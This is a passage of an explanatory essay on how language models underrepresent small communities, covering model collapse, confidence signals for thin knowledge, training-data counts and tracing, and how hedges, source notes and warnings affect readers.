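But the largest editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones, and more than ten times as much as the smallest. There was little effect in Sub-Saharan Africa. The share of translations made from English rose from 68% to 81%.

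The Greenlandic case fits this pattern. Zhu and Walker explain that creating an article in another language used to require both knowledge of the subject and fluency in that language. With machine translation, one person can supply the subject knowledge and leave the corrections to a fluent editor. The Greenlandic edition received drafts but had almost no editors to correct them. Average quality across all editions could still be high, because most translations went to editions with many editors. If 990 of 1,000 translations went to such editions and were fine, and the other ten went to an edition like the Greenlandic one and were nonsense, only 1% would be bad.

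The experiment also concerns a 2019 system that translated articles people had written. A chatbot can now write an article without a human original, so the finding about quality may not apply to such articles. Even an accurate translation of an article based on what the five visitors saw would, like other copies, add no new observations.

### From the crawl to the next model

A page that Common Crawl has saved may still not influence any model. Developers remove duplicates and pages they judge low-quality, and they may give a well-known encyclopedia more weight than a hotel's blog. Visokay and colleagues point out that the effect of AI text on later models depends on this weighting.

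Retrieval is a faster route than training, because a chatbot that searches the web can find an AI-written page soon after somebody posts it. At the Fijian rate of pages per speaker, the invented community would have about 110 pages in the crawl, so one website owner could double the number in an afternoon. The new pages might also rank higher in search results than the old ones, since their titles would match the questions people type.

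Nobody seems to have traced a false claim about a small community from one model's answer to a web page and then into another model's answer. The models people use have not shown a general decline so far, and Wright and colleagues found more distinct claims in newer models' answers than in older ones. Most of the evidence that later models could lose knowledge comes from probability theory and from experiments that deliberately train models on earlier models' output.

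### How a custom disappears

*Model collapse* is the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less and less well and lost the rarest content first.

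Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the true share of each of the invented community's four mourning customs. It writes 100 texts about mourning, each describing one custom, and the next model learns only from those. The fourth custom has a 1% chance of appearing in any one text, so the chance that all 100 leave it out is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it does appear, the second model learns whatever share it happened to have in those 100 texts and writes another 100.

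| Rounds of training | Chance that the fourth custom has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The custom can also become more common by chance. Its average share over many repetitions of this experiment stays at 1%, because the few runs in which it spreads balance the many in which it dies out. But once its share reaches zero in a run, it stays there unless new human text reintroduces it, because the next model has nothing to learn the custom from.

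This happens even if every model copies its training text without bias. Real models often overproduce common answers, which makes the loss much faster. A temperature of 0.5, which squares and rescales the probabilities, cuts the fourth custom's share to about 0.02%, so the chance of losing it in a single round is 98%.

The number of texts matters just as much. The chance of losing a 1% custom in the first round falls from 37% with 100 texts to about one in 23,000 with 1,000. A custom that 1% of French families follow is probably safe, because people write about France all the time. In a community of 20,000, 1% is 200 people, and there may never be even 100 texts about how the community mourns.

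### What keeping human text can save

Critics soon objected that developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original human text and added each new model's output to it, and errors no longer grew without limit. This is a strong reply to the prediction that language models in general will degrade, since older human text is still available and people keep writing more.

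This is less reassuring for small communities. Suppose one of 100 human texts describes the fourth custom, and nine rounds of models each add 100 texts that don't mention it. The original text remains, but it is now one in 1,000, so a model that learned the proportions exactly would mention the custom in one of every 1,000 answers. Developers could prevent this by giving human text more weight, if they can tell which texts people wrote.

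They also can't keep a text that nobody wrote. The five visitors probably never saw the fourth custom, so it may already be missing from the human record. New human writing would help, but slowly. If ten of every 100 texts in a round were new and came from randomly chosen families, there would be about a 10% chance per round that any of them described the fourth custom.

### Training several different models

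In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West tested whether a group of different models resists collapse better than a single model. They divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among one, two, four or sixteen copies of the same small model and trained each copy on its own part. Each copy then wrote new text. The researchers pooled this text, divided it equally among the copies for further training, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

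They judged the models by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty −log *p* on real text that the models had not trained on. A perplexity of 20 means a model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had the most text to learn from, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest average perplexity. Groups of sixteen started badly, because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved over time. Larger models collapsed faster when there were only one or two of them. Replacing 10% of the text with original human writing in each round helped, but the number of models mattered more.

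These models had 125 to 350 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Hodel and West estimate for leading chatbots. In the main experiment, the software also searched for the most likely continuation each time, which removes variety faster than random sampling does. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text overall, so a model could lose the fourth mourning custom with no visible change in its score.

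The result also does not show that the existing market provides protection. Hodel and West's models differed because they were trained on different text, while competing companies train on much of the same web. They count models with the formula that Wright and colleagues used for claims, which gives a lower effective number when models contribute unequally. If one of two models produced 90% of the AI text that later models trained on, the effective number would be 1.4.

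Dividing text at random wouldn't help the invented community either. If each visitor wrote one page, at least eleven of the sixteen models would receive none of the five pages. Dividing text by field or community would be more promising, and Hodel and West compare their groups to models built that way. A model trained on the community's own recordings could keep the year of mourning in circulation. The community's members should decide whether they want their recordings used that way, and the First Peoples' Cultural Council warns that communities aren't getting adequate information about the risks of handing over their data.

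### When people carry the description

*Knowledge collapse* is a loss of variety in what people know, and it can happen even if no model is trained on another's output. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) describes a simulation in which people can learn about a subject by traditional means or more cheaply from AI, whose answers cluster around the most common views. In the main version of the simulation, when AI was 20% cheaper, people's beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it had no price advantage.

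The number depends on Peterson's assumptions and isn't a forecast, but the problem it illustrates does apply to small communities. Asking a chatbot about mourning takes ten seconds, while finding someone from the community might take weeks, so the time saved is far more than 20%. But most people who ask the chatbot would never have looked for someone from the community, and they lose nothing by getting the common answer.

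Models can also influence what community members themselves write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures, with and without a model suggesting text as they typed. The suggestions increased Americans' efficiency more than Indians'. They also moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, changing both what the participants wrote and how they wrote it.

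India has over a billion people and an enormous amount of text online, so the suggestions might suit members of a small community even less. When a woman in the invented community types "We mourned my father for", the software might suggest "seven days", and she would ignore it and type "a year". She might more readily accept a later suggestion about friends bringing flowers, particularly if she is writing in her second language and the sentence sounds better than her own. This matters because the remedy for model collapse is new human text. Her page would still record the year of mourning, but other details on it might come from the model.

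Descriptions can change customs as well as texts. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people differ from most things scientists classify because they can learn how others describe them and behave differently as a result. The description may then have to change too. Hacking called this cycle a *looping effect*. One of his examples was multiple personality, a diagnosis whose typical symptoms changed as patients and therapists learned what to expect.

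A young man from the invented community who grew up in a distant city might ask a chatbot how to mourn his father and follow the answer. Other families might keep the year of mourning more strictly because outsiders get it wrong. Hacking wrote mainly about experts and institutions with some power over the people they classified, and nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots similarly affect a small community's customs. If half of the families that mourn for forty days or a year changed to seven days, the share that mourns for seven would rise from 60% to about 80%. A chatbot that had always answered "seven days" would then be right more often without learning anything new about the community.

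## Whether a model can detect that its knowledge is thin

If a chatbot could detect that it knew little about a community, it could warn the reader, search the web or decline to answer. To do this, it would need a signal, such as a confidence score, that its software can compute along with the answer. The signal could indicate that the answer may be wrong, or that the material behind it may cover only part of the community. Researchers have designed most signals to detect wrong answers, and a signal that does this well can completely miss gaps in coverage.

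### A right answer from partial material

Suppose someone asks for the most common mourning period in the invented community, and a model answers "seven days" with 99% confidence. The answer is right and the confidence is justified, but the model may have read nothing about the other three customs, which 40% of families follow. Even a perfect error detector would not reveal that gap.

Some signals make a model that has learned less look better informed. Suppose one model has learned all four customs in their true proportions, while another has learned only the seven-day custom. When a reader asks "How long do they mourn?", the first model gives "seven days" a probability of about 0.6 and the second gives it nearly 1. The second model looks more certain because its training data included no families that do anything else.

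A model might at least detect how much it has read. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained small models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, and then asked the models to recall all of one person's entries in order. The smaller models often recalled too few entries or made up extra ones. With enough parameters and enough training examples, the models usually recalled the right number. If this carries over to chatbots, a chatbot might be able to warn users that it had read only about five pages on a community.

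However, the task was easier than that, because each entry carried its writer's name and a number, and the researchers also trained the models on examples of the task. The training data also included every entry that existed. The year of mourning is more like an entry that someone wrote but that isn't in the training data, so a model couldn't count it.

### When a question has several right answers

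The simplest signal is *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Software can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and measure how closely the answers agree.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 versions and combinations of these signals on GPT-4.1 and four open models. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another asked for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third left out information needed to answer it, so the model should have asked what the user meant. The table shows how well three of the signals separated good responses from bad ones, averaged over the five models. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

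| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The signals got worse for opposite reasons. If a question has *N* equally good answers and a model knows them all, each gets a probability of about 1/*N*, so a right answer looks like a guess. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and kept to it, which made them look certain.

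When asked "How long do they mourn?", a model that has learned several customs may look unsure, while one that treats all families as alike may look certain. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that error detectors improved when they also received a signal that a question was ambiguous, even if that signal was only a software prediction. One of its examples is a question about the levels in a video game, where both 256 and 21 are valid answers. But to label the mourning question as ambiguous, the software would need some indication that families differ, and the model's training text may contain none.

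The stated confidence of larger models may be a better guide to whether their answers are right. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855, compared with 0.427 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. All the questions were in English and were about general facts, so the scores would probably be lower on questions about small communities.

### Asking the same model again

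Agreement among repeated answers helps detect errors only when a model's mistakes vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For each trivia or science question that a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

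AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. A standard measure of agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

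Sparse coverage of a community could easily lead a model to make self-consistent errors. Suppose one visitor misheard a host and wrote that the community mourns for three days, and many websites copied the mistake. A model trained on those pages might give "three days" a probability of 0.95 and one other answer 0.05. Ten samples would then all repeat the visitor's mistake 60% of the time, or 97% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, the setting that Tan and colleagues used.

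When the samples differ, a right answer among them may be there by luck, as Chen and colleagues point out.

A second model often doesn't share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the internal states of two models as they processed an answer. This raised ranking quality from 0.79 to 0.87 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's self-consistent errors in science.

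However, a second model may not know enough to judge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges marked answers to business and finance questions without an answer key. The judges agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A second model is similarly unlikely to spot a mistake about mourning if it has read nothing more reliable than the first model has.

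### Asking in other languages

A model might also give different answers in different languages, since it learned from different text in each. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used agreement between languages to decide when a model should *abstain*, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person or another source. The method has five steps:

1. **Translate.** A translation program puts a multiple-choice question and its options into several other languages, usually six.
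2. **Ask.** The model answers in each language, and the program translates the answers back.
3. **Choose.** Software picks the answer whose wording is most similar, on average, to all the answers.
4. **Score.** Software compares the meaning of the chosen answer with that of each other answer. The average similarity is the confidence score, except that any similarity above 0.8 is first multiplied by 1.5.
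5. **Answer or abstain.** The system gives the chosen answer if the score is above a cutoff, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the chosen answer has similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to the other five. The score is (3 × 1.35 + 2 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.93. The system would answer, because the score is above 0.64, the cutoff Duwal used for two of the models. If only one similarity were 0.9 and the other four were 0.3, the score would be 0.51 and the system would abstain.

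Duwal tested five models on 200 general-knowledge questions in each of six languages. In Bengali, the best result with the method was 71.2% higher than the best result without it. It was also higher in Indonesian (21.4%), Swahili (20.1%) and English (15.5%). It was 24.6% lower in Yoruba, possibly because of poor translation, and 11.6% lower in Japanese.

The 71% gain in Bengali compares scores calculated in two different ways, so it doesn't mean that the models answered 71% more questions correctly. Without the method, the score was the share of questions answered correctly. With it, the score was the share of questions that the system either answered correctly or was right to decline, multiplied by the share it answered. Suppose a model answers 49 of 200 questions correctly, or 24.5%. If it then declines 60 of the questions it would have got wrong, its score rises to (49 + 60) / 200 × 140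 / 200, or about 38%. It gives 60 fewer wrong answers, which is a real benefit, but it still gives only 49 right ones.

The best Bengali score without the method was 24.5%, about what random guessing would get with four options. The software may have failed to recognize some right answers, so part of the improvement could come from formatting. Duwal also chose the cutoffs using the same results the paper reports, which tends to make the method look better than it would on new questions.

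For a small community, agreement between languages could be misleading if the French and Spanish pages are translations of English pages written by visitors. Comparing languages also would not reveal something missing from all of them, such as the gaps in Igbo cultural knowledge that Uzor and colleagues found in both English and Igbo. The method is more promising where writers in different languages disagree, as they may about the peoples on China's southwestern border.

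### Confidence in sixteen African languages

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested whether confidence scores could show when to pass a question to a person. The main test has 500 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 African languages and in English. The questions cover five school and general-knowledge subjects, and people translated them from English. The main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

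Token probability had a ranking quality of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence ranked answers less well, at 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages. The models also got about half as many questions right in the African languages.

Confidence scores may rank answers badly simply because the questions are hard. Grimbly tested this in two ways, using the error rates of more than 5,000 other models on the English questions as one measure of difficulty. The first test kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched the African level. The gap in ranking quality almost disappeared, because confidence also ranked answers to hard English questions poorly, with a ranking quality of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

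The second comparison grouped questions by their difficulty in English and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But a question that is easy in English may still be hard for a model in Ewe, and the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. Grimbly concludes that the study can't separate the effect of weaker confidence signals from that of harder questions. Either way, the models' confidence would be a worse guide to which answers to trust in Ewe than in English.

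### Answering as reliably as in English

Grimbly also measured the practical effect of the poor ranking, using *coverage-to-match-risk*. This is the largest share of questions a model can answer in a language, starting with those it is most confident about, without exceeding its error rate on all the English questions. "Coverage" here means the share of questions a model answers, not how much of a community's variety its material includes.

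Suppose a model gets 20% of English questions wrong. It then answers ten questions in another language and gets four right. The table lists these ten answers from most to least confident.

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share wrong so far | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 43% | 50% | 56% | 60% |

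The model can give only the two of its ten answers it is most confident in before the error rate goes above 20%, so its coverage-to-match-risk is 20%. If it had been most confident in its four right answers, it could have given five answers with one mistake, which would have raised its coverage to 50%.

Across the seven models and 16 languages, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions while being as reliable as it was in English, so it would have to decline about 462 of the 500. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let it answer 50.8%. Swahili had the highest actual figure, about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. The results could be worse in practice, because Grimbly chose each cutoff after seeing which answers were right.

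Agreement among samples did worst. The figure was zero for the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 samples. Even the answers on which a model's samples agreed most were wrong more often than its English answers.

These results probably understate what the best current models can do. The models tested were fairly small, and four of the seven belong to the Qwen family. Ranking quality rose with accuracy, so models that know more in Yoruba or Wolof should also have more useful confidence scores in those languages. But in both Qwen series, the gap with English was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion, because the larger models improved much more in English.

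The questions also test little cultural knowledge. A translated mathematics problem doesn't test whether a model knows how Ewe speakers mourn. Uzor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can make pattern-matching look like understanding. Some of the 16 languages have tens of millions of speakers, and none belongs to a people of only 20,000.

### Why recalibration does not help

A common remedy for overconfidence is *recalibration*. Developers compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers, then adjust the confidence scores to match. If answers at 90% confidence are right only 45% of the time, the software changes 90% to 45%.

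Grimbly did this separately for each model and language, which reduced the average calibration error in the African languages from about 43 points to about 5. But on the questions used for this check, the share that the models could answer at their English error rate stayed at about 7.5%. In the example above, recalibration might lower the confidence in the third answer from 90% to 45% and in the fourth from 80% to 40%, but the third answer, which is wrong, would still rank above the fourth.

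The adjusted scores would still give a reader a more accurate idea of how reliable the answers are. But to make the adjustment, developers need questions with reliable answers, which may not exist for a small community. To improve the ranking itself, they need more information about each question, such as how often its subject appears in the training data.

### Counting what a model has read

Researchers can look for rare subjects directly if they have a model's training data. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before the model answered a question, the system counted how often the names in the question appeared in the training data. If the average was below 1,000, it searched Wikipedia first. It then checked each sentence of the answer, and if two names linked in a sentence had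 never appeared near each other in the training data, it searched again and had the model rewrite the sentence.

For names that appeared no more than ten times, this raised accuracy on one test by 10 to 17 points compared with no search. Two earlier systems, which searched when the model's internal signals suggested uncertainty, did little better than no search on the same questions. The model apparently gave little sign of uncertainty about names it had barely read about, so the count provided information that its confidence didn't.

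A count would probably identify the invented community as rare at first. If the five visitors' pages mentioned its name 300 times, the system would search before answering. But if three websites copied all the pages, the count would rise to 1,200 and the warning would disappear.

Checking whether two things appear together could also favor the copied account. If researchers extended the check from names to customs, "three days" would pass because many pages repeat the visitor's mistake, while a true statement about the fourth custom would fail because nobody has written it down. Exact matching can also treat "NYC" and "New York City" as different places, and it would count the Hani and the Akha separately unless someone specified that the names refer to related people.

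Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used training-data counts to study a model's descriptions of 110 cultures. They asked an earlier OLMo model to complete sentences about what a neighbor of a given nationality was eating or wearing. They then searched its training data for pages that linked each food or garment to that culture. They counted a page if the two appeared close together and the page either dealt mainly with that culture or had a relevant passage about it. They classified an item as memorized if it was linked much more strongly to that culture than to others.

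Cultures that appeared on more pages had more memorized items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorized no clothing items for 65 of the 110 cultures. It often named common items such as T-shirts instead, or items from a better-documented culture, as when it described Koreans wearing kimonos. A developer could use these counts to warn readers that a description of someone's clothes is based on almost no text about their culture.

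These methods count mentions or pages, but the number of independent observers would be a better guide to partial coverage. Suppose only 55% of families mourned for seven days. Five visitors to randomly chosen families would all report seven days about 5% of the time. So even if all five visitors agree, nearly half the families could plausibly do something else. If fifty such visitors agreed, the plausible share would fall to about 6%. To count independent observers, developers would have to identify copied pages and work out who had observed what. Real visitors also rarely choose their hosts at random.

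### Tracing an answer to its pages

A person can do some of this work with *OLMoTrace*, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for OLMo models. In about 4.5 seconds on average, it compares an answer with the model's full training data (3.2 billion documents for the largest model) and highlights distinctive passages that appear there word for word. Users can open the matching documents and often find the address of the original web page.

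Someone from the invented community could ask OLMo how the community mourns, open the matching pages for "seven days", and find that they all lead back to one visitor. This would reveal partial coverage more directly than any confidence score, but someone would still have to read the pages and recognize who is missing from them.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a page in its training data doesn't prove that the page caused the answer or that the answer is true. The lack of a match doesn't show that the model made something up, because it may have reworded text from its training data. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports finding no match in a model's training data for a substantial portion of the passages that the model had generated with high probability.

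Outsiders can't trace answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude this way because the companies don't release their full training data. The companies could run such a tool themselves and, without publishing the pages, tell readers how many separate sources mention a community. Outsiders may not have access to token probabilities either. *Why Don't You Know?* could not get them for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Without them, outsiders are left with stated confidence and repeated sampling, which both did worse than token probability in Grimbly's study.

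Open training data can sometimes stand in for closed data, because developers draw on much of the same web. Using counts from OLMo 2's data, Min and colleagues raised GPT-5-chat's score on one test to 59.7, compared with 51.0 for the best alternative. The substitute is probably less reliable for a small community. Two collections that both contain thousands of pages about France will give similar counts, but the only page by a woman who mourned her father for a year might be in just one of them.

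## How to tell readers that a description is partial

Even if a chatbot's developers can detect that it was trained on very little text about the invented community, they still have to decide what to show readers. They could put "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen, have the chatbot refuse to answer, or choose something in between. The table compares seven options.

| Option | What the reader learns | What the chatbot needs |
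|---|---|---|
| General warning | Any answer could be wrong | Nothing |
| Hedged wording | This answer may be wrong | A sign that the answer is doubtful |
| Confidence figure | How likely this answer is to be right | A score that matches its accuracy |
| Source note | Who wrote the evidence, and when | The authors and dates of the pages |
| Statement of variation | Families follow different customs | Evidence that they do |
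| Referral | Where members describe themselves | A community source that welcomes questions |
| Abstention | The chatbot won't answer | A rule for when to decline |

Readers can learn from a general warning, a hedge or a confidence figure that an answer may be wrong, but not that a correct answer leaves people out.

### One answer written three ways

Suppose three of the five visitors stayed with families that mourned for seven days, and two with families that mourned for forty. The last visit was in 1998. A chatbot answers, "They mourn for seven days."

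With a hedge, the answer becomes "I'm not sure, but I think they mourn for seven days." This is short, and it discourages the reader from relying on the number. But most families do mourn for seven days, so the hedge casts doubt on the part of the answer that is roughly right. A reader who finds "seven days" on another website will stop doubting the answer without learning about the forty days.

With a source note, a model's answer could read "They mourn for seven days, according to three of the five visitors who wrote about them. The last visit was in 1998, and none of the five belonged to the community." Readers can see how old and thin the evidence is, and a member of the community can see why the answer is incomplete. However, readers still have to work out for themselves what five outsiders might have missed. Some may even find the note reassuring, because five witnesses can seem like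 enough.

A statement of variation could read "Some families mourn for seven days and others for forty. Visitors have described only five families, so there may be other customs too." A reader who later meets the woman whose family mourns for a year has no reason to think she is confused. But the statement leaves out which custom is most common, so a guest who wants to know when to bring food still has to ask the family. The chatbot can also write the first sentence only if the visitors happened to see both customs. There was about an 8% chance that all five would stay with seven-day families, and then it could have written only that there may be other customs.

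### General warnings about AI

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better than the usual one. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations about health topics such as diabetes and loneliness. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below the conversations. Four other groups first read cards about the risks of language models, and each card gave an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of these four groups also read about how models produce text.

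People who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information, at 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the usual line. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear effect. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their average confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many wrote afterwards that people should verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how.

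The cards' effects varied with how much participants knew about language models, which the averages don't show. Among those who saw only the usual line, the people who knew least trusted the models most and were surest about when to rely on them. The cards reduced both their trust and their certainty, while people who knew more became more certain. Some of the lost certainty may have been an improvement, if those people had been too sure. The study doesn't show whether it was, because it measured how confident people felt about their decisions, not how good the decisions were.

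The study covered only health, and the cards' effects varied by use. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with an impairment, but had no clear effect on preferences for companionship or lifestyle advice. The cards may or may not have an effect when people ask about communities. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical answer can also ask a doctor, while a reader on another continent may have nobody to ask about a community's mourning customs.

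Real readers would probably also pay less attention. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds and came with questions, which few people would tolerate before asking about a community's customs. No group saw the conversations without any warning, so the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

A hedge applies to one answer, so it can tell a reader more than a warning that appears under every answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers based on the output of Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, four of them right and four wrong. For some participants, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal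 one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Participants could also search the web.

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Were right overall | Were right when the AI was right | Were right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
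| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Adding "I'm not sure" to the AI's answers made people more accurate, mainly because fewer of them accepted wrong answers. An impersonal hedge had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, which isn't surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time. The first-person hedge also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid it.

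A hedge may help less with descriptions of communities. When a participant in this study doubted a "yes", the only other answer was "no". A reader who doubts "seven days" has no single answer to switch to, and a web search may only bring up the visitors' pages again.

Small changes in wording can also affect how much readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so some of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be chance. Still, a developer can't assume that a moderate-sounding phrase will make readers moderately careful.

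Readers may also stop noticing hedges they see all the time. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, which compares languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, along with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

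Hedging is normal in Japanese, and when Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express how certain it was, 59% of the phrases it used in Japanese expressed weak certainty. Yet participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. The researchers conclude that people discount hedges where hedges are common.

This is plausible, but participants also relied on confident answers more often in Japanese (79% of the time) than in English (66%), so they may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese whatever words it used. They were also responding to lifelong habits of speech rather than to one chatbot that hedges too much. The study covered only large languages, so it can't show how people would read a hedge in the language of a small community.

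### Percentages

People disagree about what a confidence figure means, even though it looks more precise than "I'm not sure". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans who use chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that an answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

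Readers may also mistake a confidence score for the share of a group that follows a custom. A reader who sees "They mourn for seven days (60% confidence)" might think that 60% of families do so. In the invented community this would happen to be correct, but a chatbot that had read only about families who mourn for seven days might display 99%, and the same reader would conclude that almost every family does.

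Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American adults each judged one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label or percentage, some with icons of their sources, and some with neither. These additions slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Outsiders who read about a small community rarely learn whether what they read was right, so their first impressions may last much longer.

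More detailed uncertainty scores can discourage people from checking an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to difficult medical questions and showed the model's uncertainty in one of three ways or not at all. A single score for the whole answer didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or how often they were right. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. When each reasoning step had its own score, people searched the web less and opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores.

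One participant who saw scores for each step didn't verify the answers because the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information. A long note about the gaps in a description could also discourage checking if readers take it as proof that somebody has already looked into the matter.

### Showing readers what is missing

Nobody seems to have tested whether a note about coverage changes what chatbot users believe about a community. In the closest study, *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for Wikipedia that underlines sentences in an English article where the French, Russian or Chinese edition has additional facts, and displays those facts in English beside the text. Twenty-one people answered quizzes about dishes such as injera and paella, once with the extension and once with Wikipedia's ordinary language links.

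Participants answered 91% of the quiz questions correctly with the extension and 73% without it, and finished in about 12 minutes instead of 21. But the researchers wrote the questions from facts that the extension displayed, so these results mostly show that people can find information when it is shown to them. The interviews and written comments are more relevant here, because several participants had assumed that the English article contained everything in the other editions and were surprised to learn that it didn't.

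Two participants came to trust Wikipedia less. One of them planned to rely more on AI tools, which "have all the information in one place". Telling readers about a source's gaps can therefore lead them to switch to a source that doesn't disclose its own. The sample was very small, and eight of the participants were students in the course where the project began.

The extension also can't display a custom that nobody has written down. A note that visitors have described only five families would at least warn readers that such customs might exist.

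A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people an answer about a custom in an unfamiliar community, either plain, hedged, with a source note, or with a statement that practices vary. They could then ask what share of families follow the custom, and whether a woman from the community who describes a different one is probably mistaken. A good note would make readers' estimates more accurate and make them more willing to believe her. The test should also include a well-documented community, because a note that makes readers doubt every description equally isn't much use.

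Such a note should probably appear in the answer itself. Even in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was often wrong, participants opened its links for only about a third of the questions. If the date 1998 appears only on the linked page, most readers may never see it.

### What warnings and refusals can cost

A warning on every answer doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Fifty of the 1,000 answers are about small communities, and 30 of those are wrong. If every answer carries a warning, 10% of the answers with warnings are wrong. If only the 50 answers about small communities carry one, 60% of the answers with warnings are wrong, so readers who see a warning have good reason to be careful.

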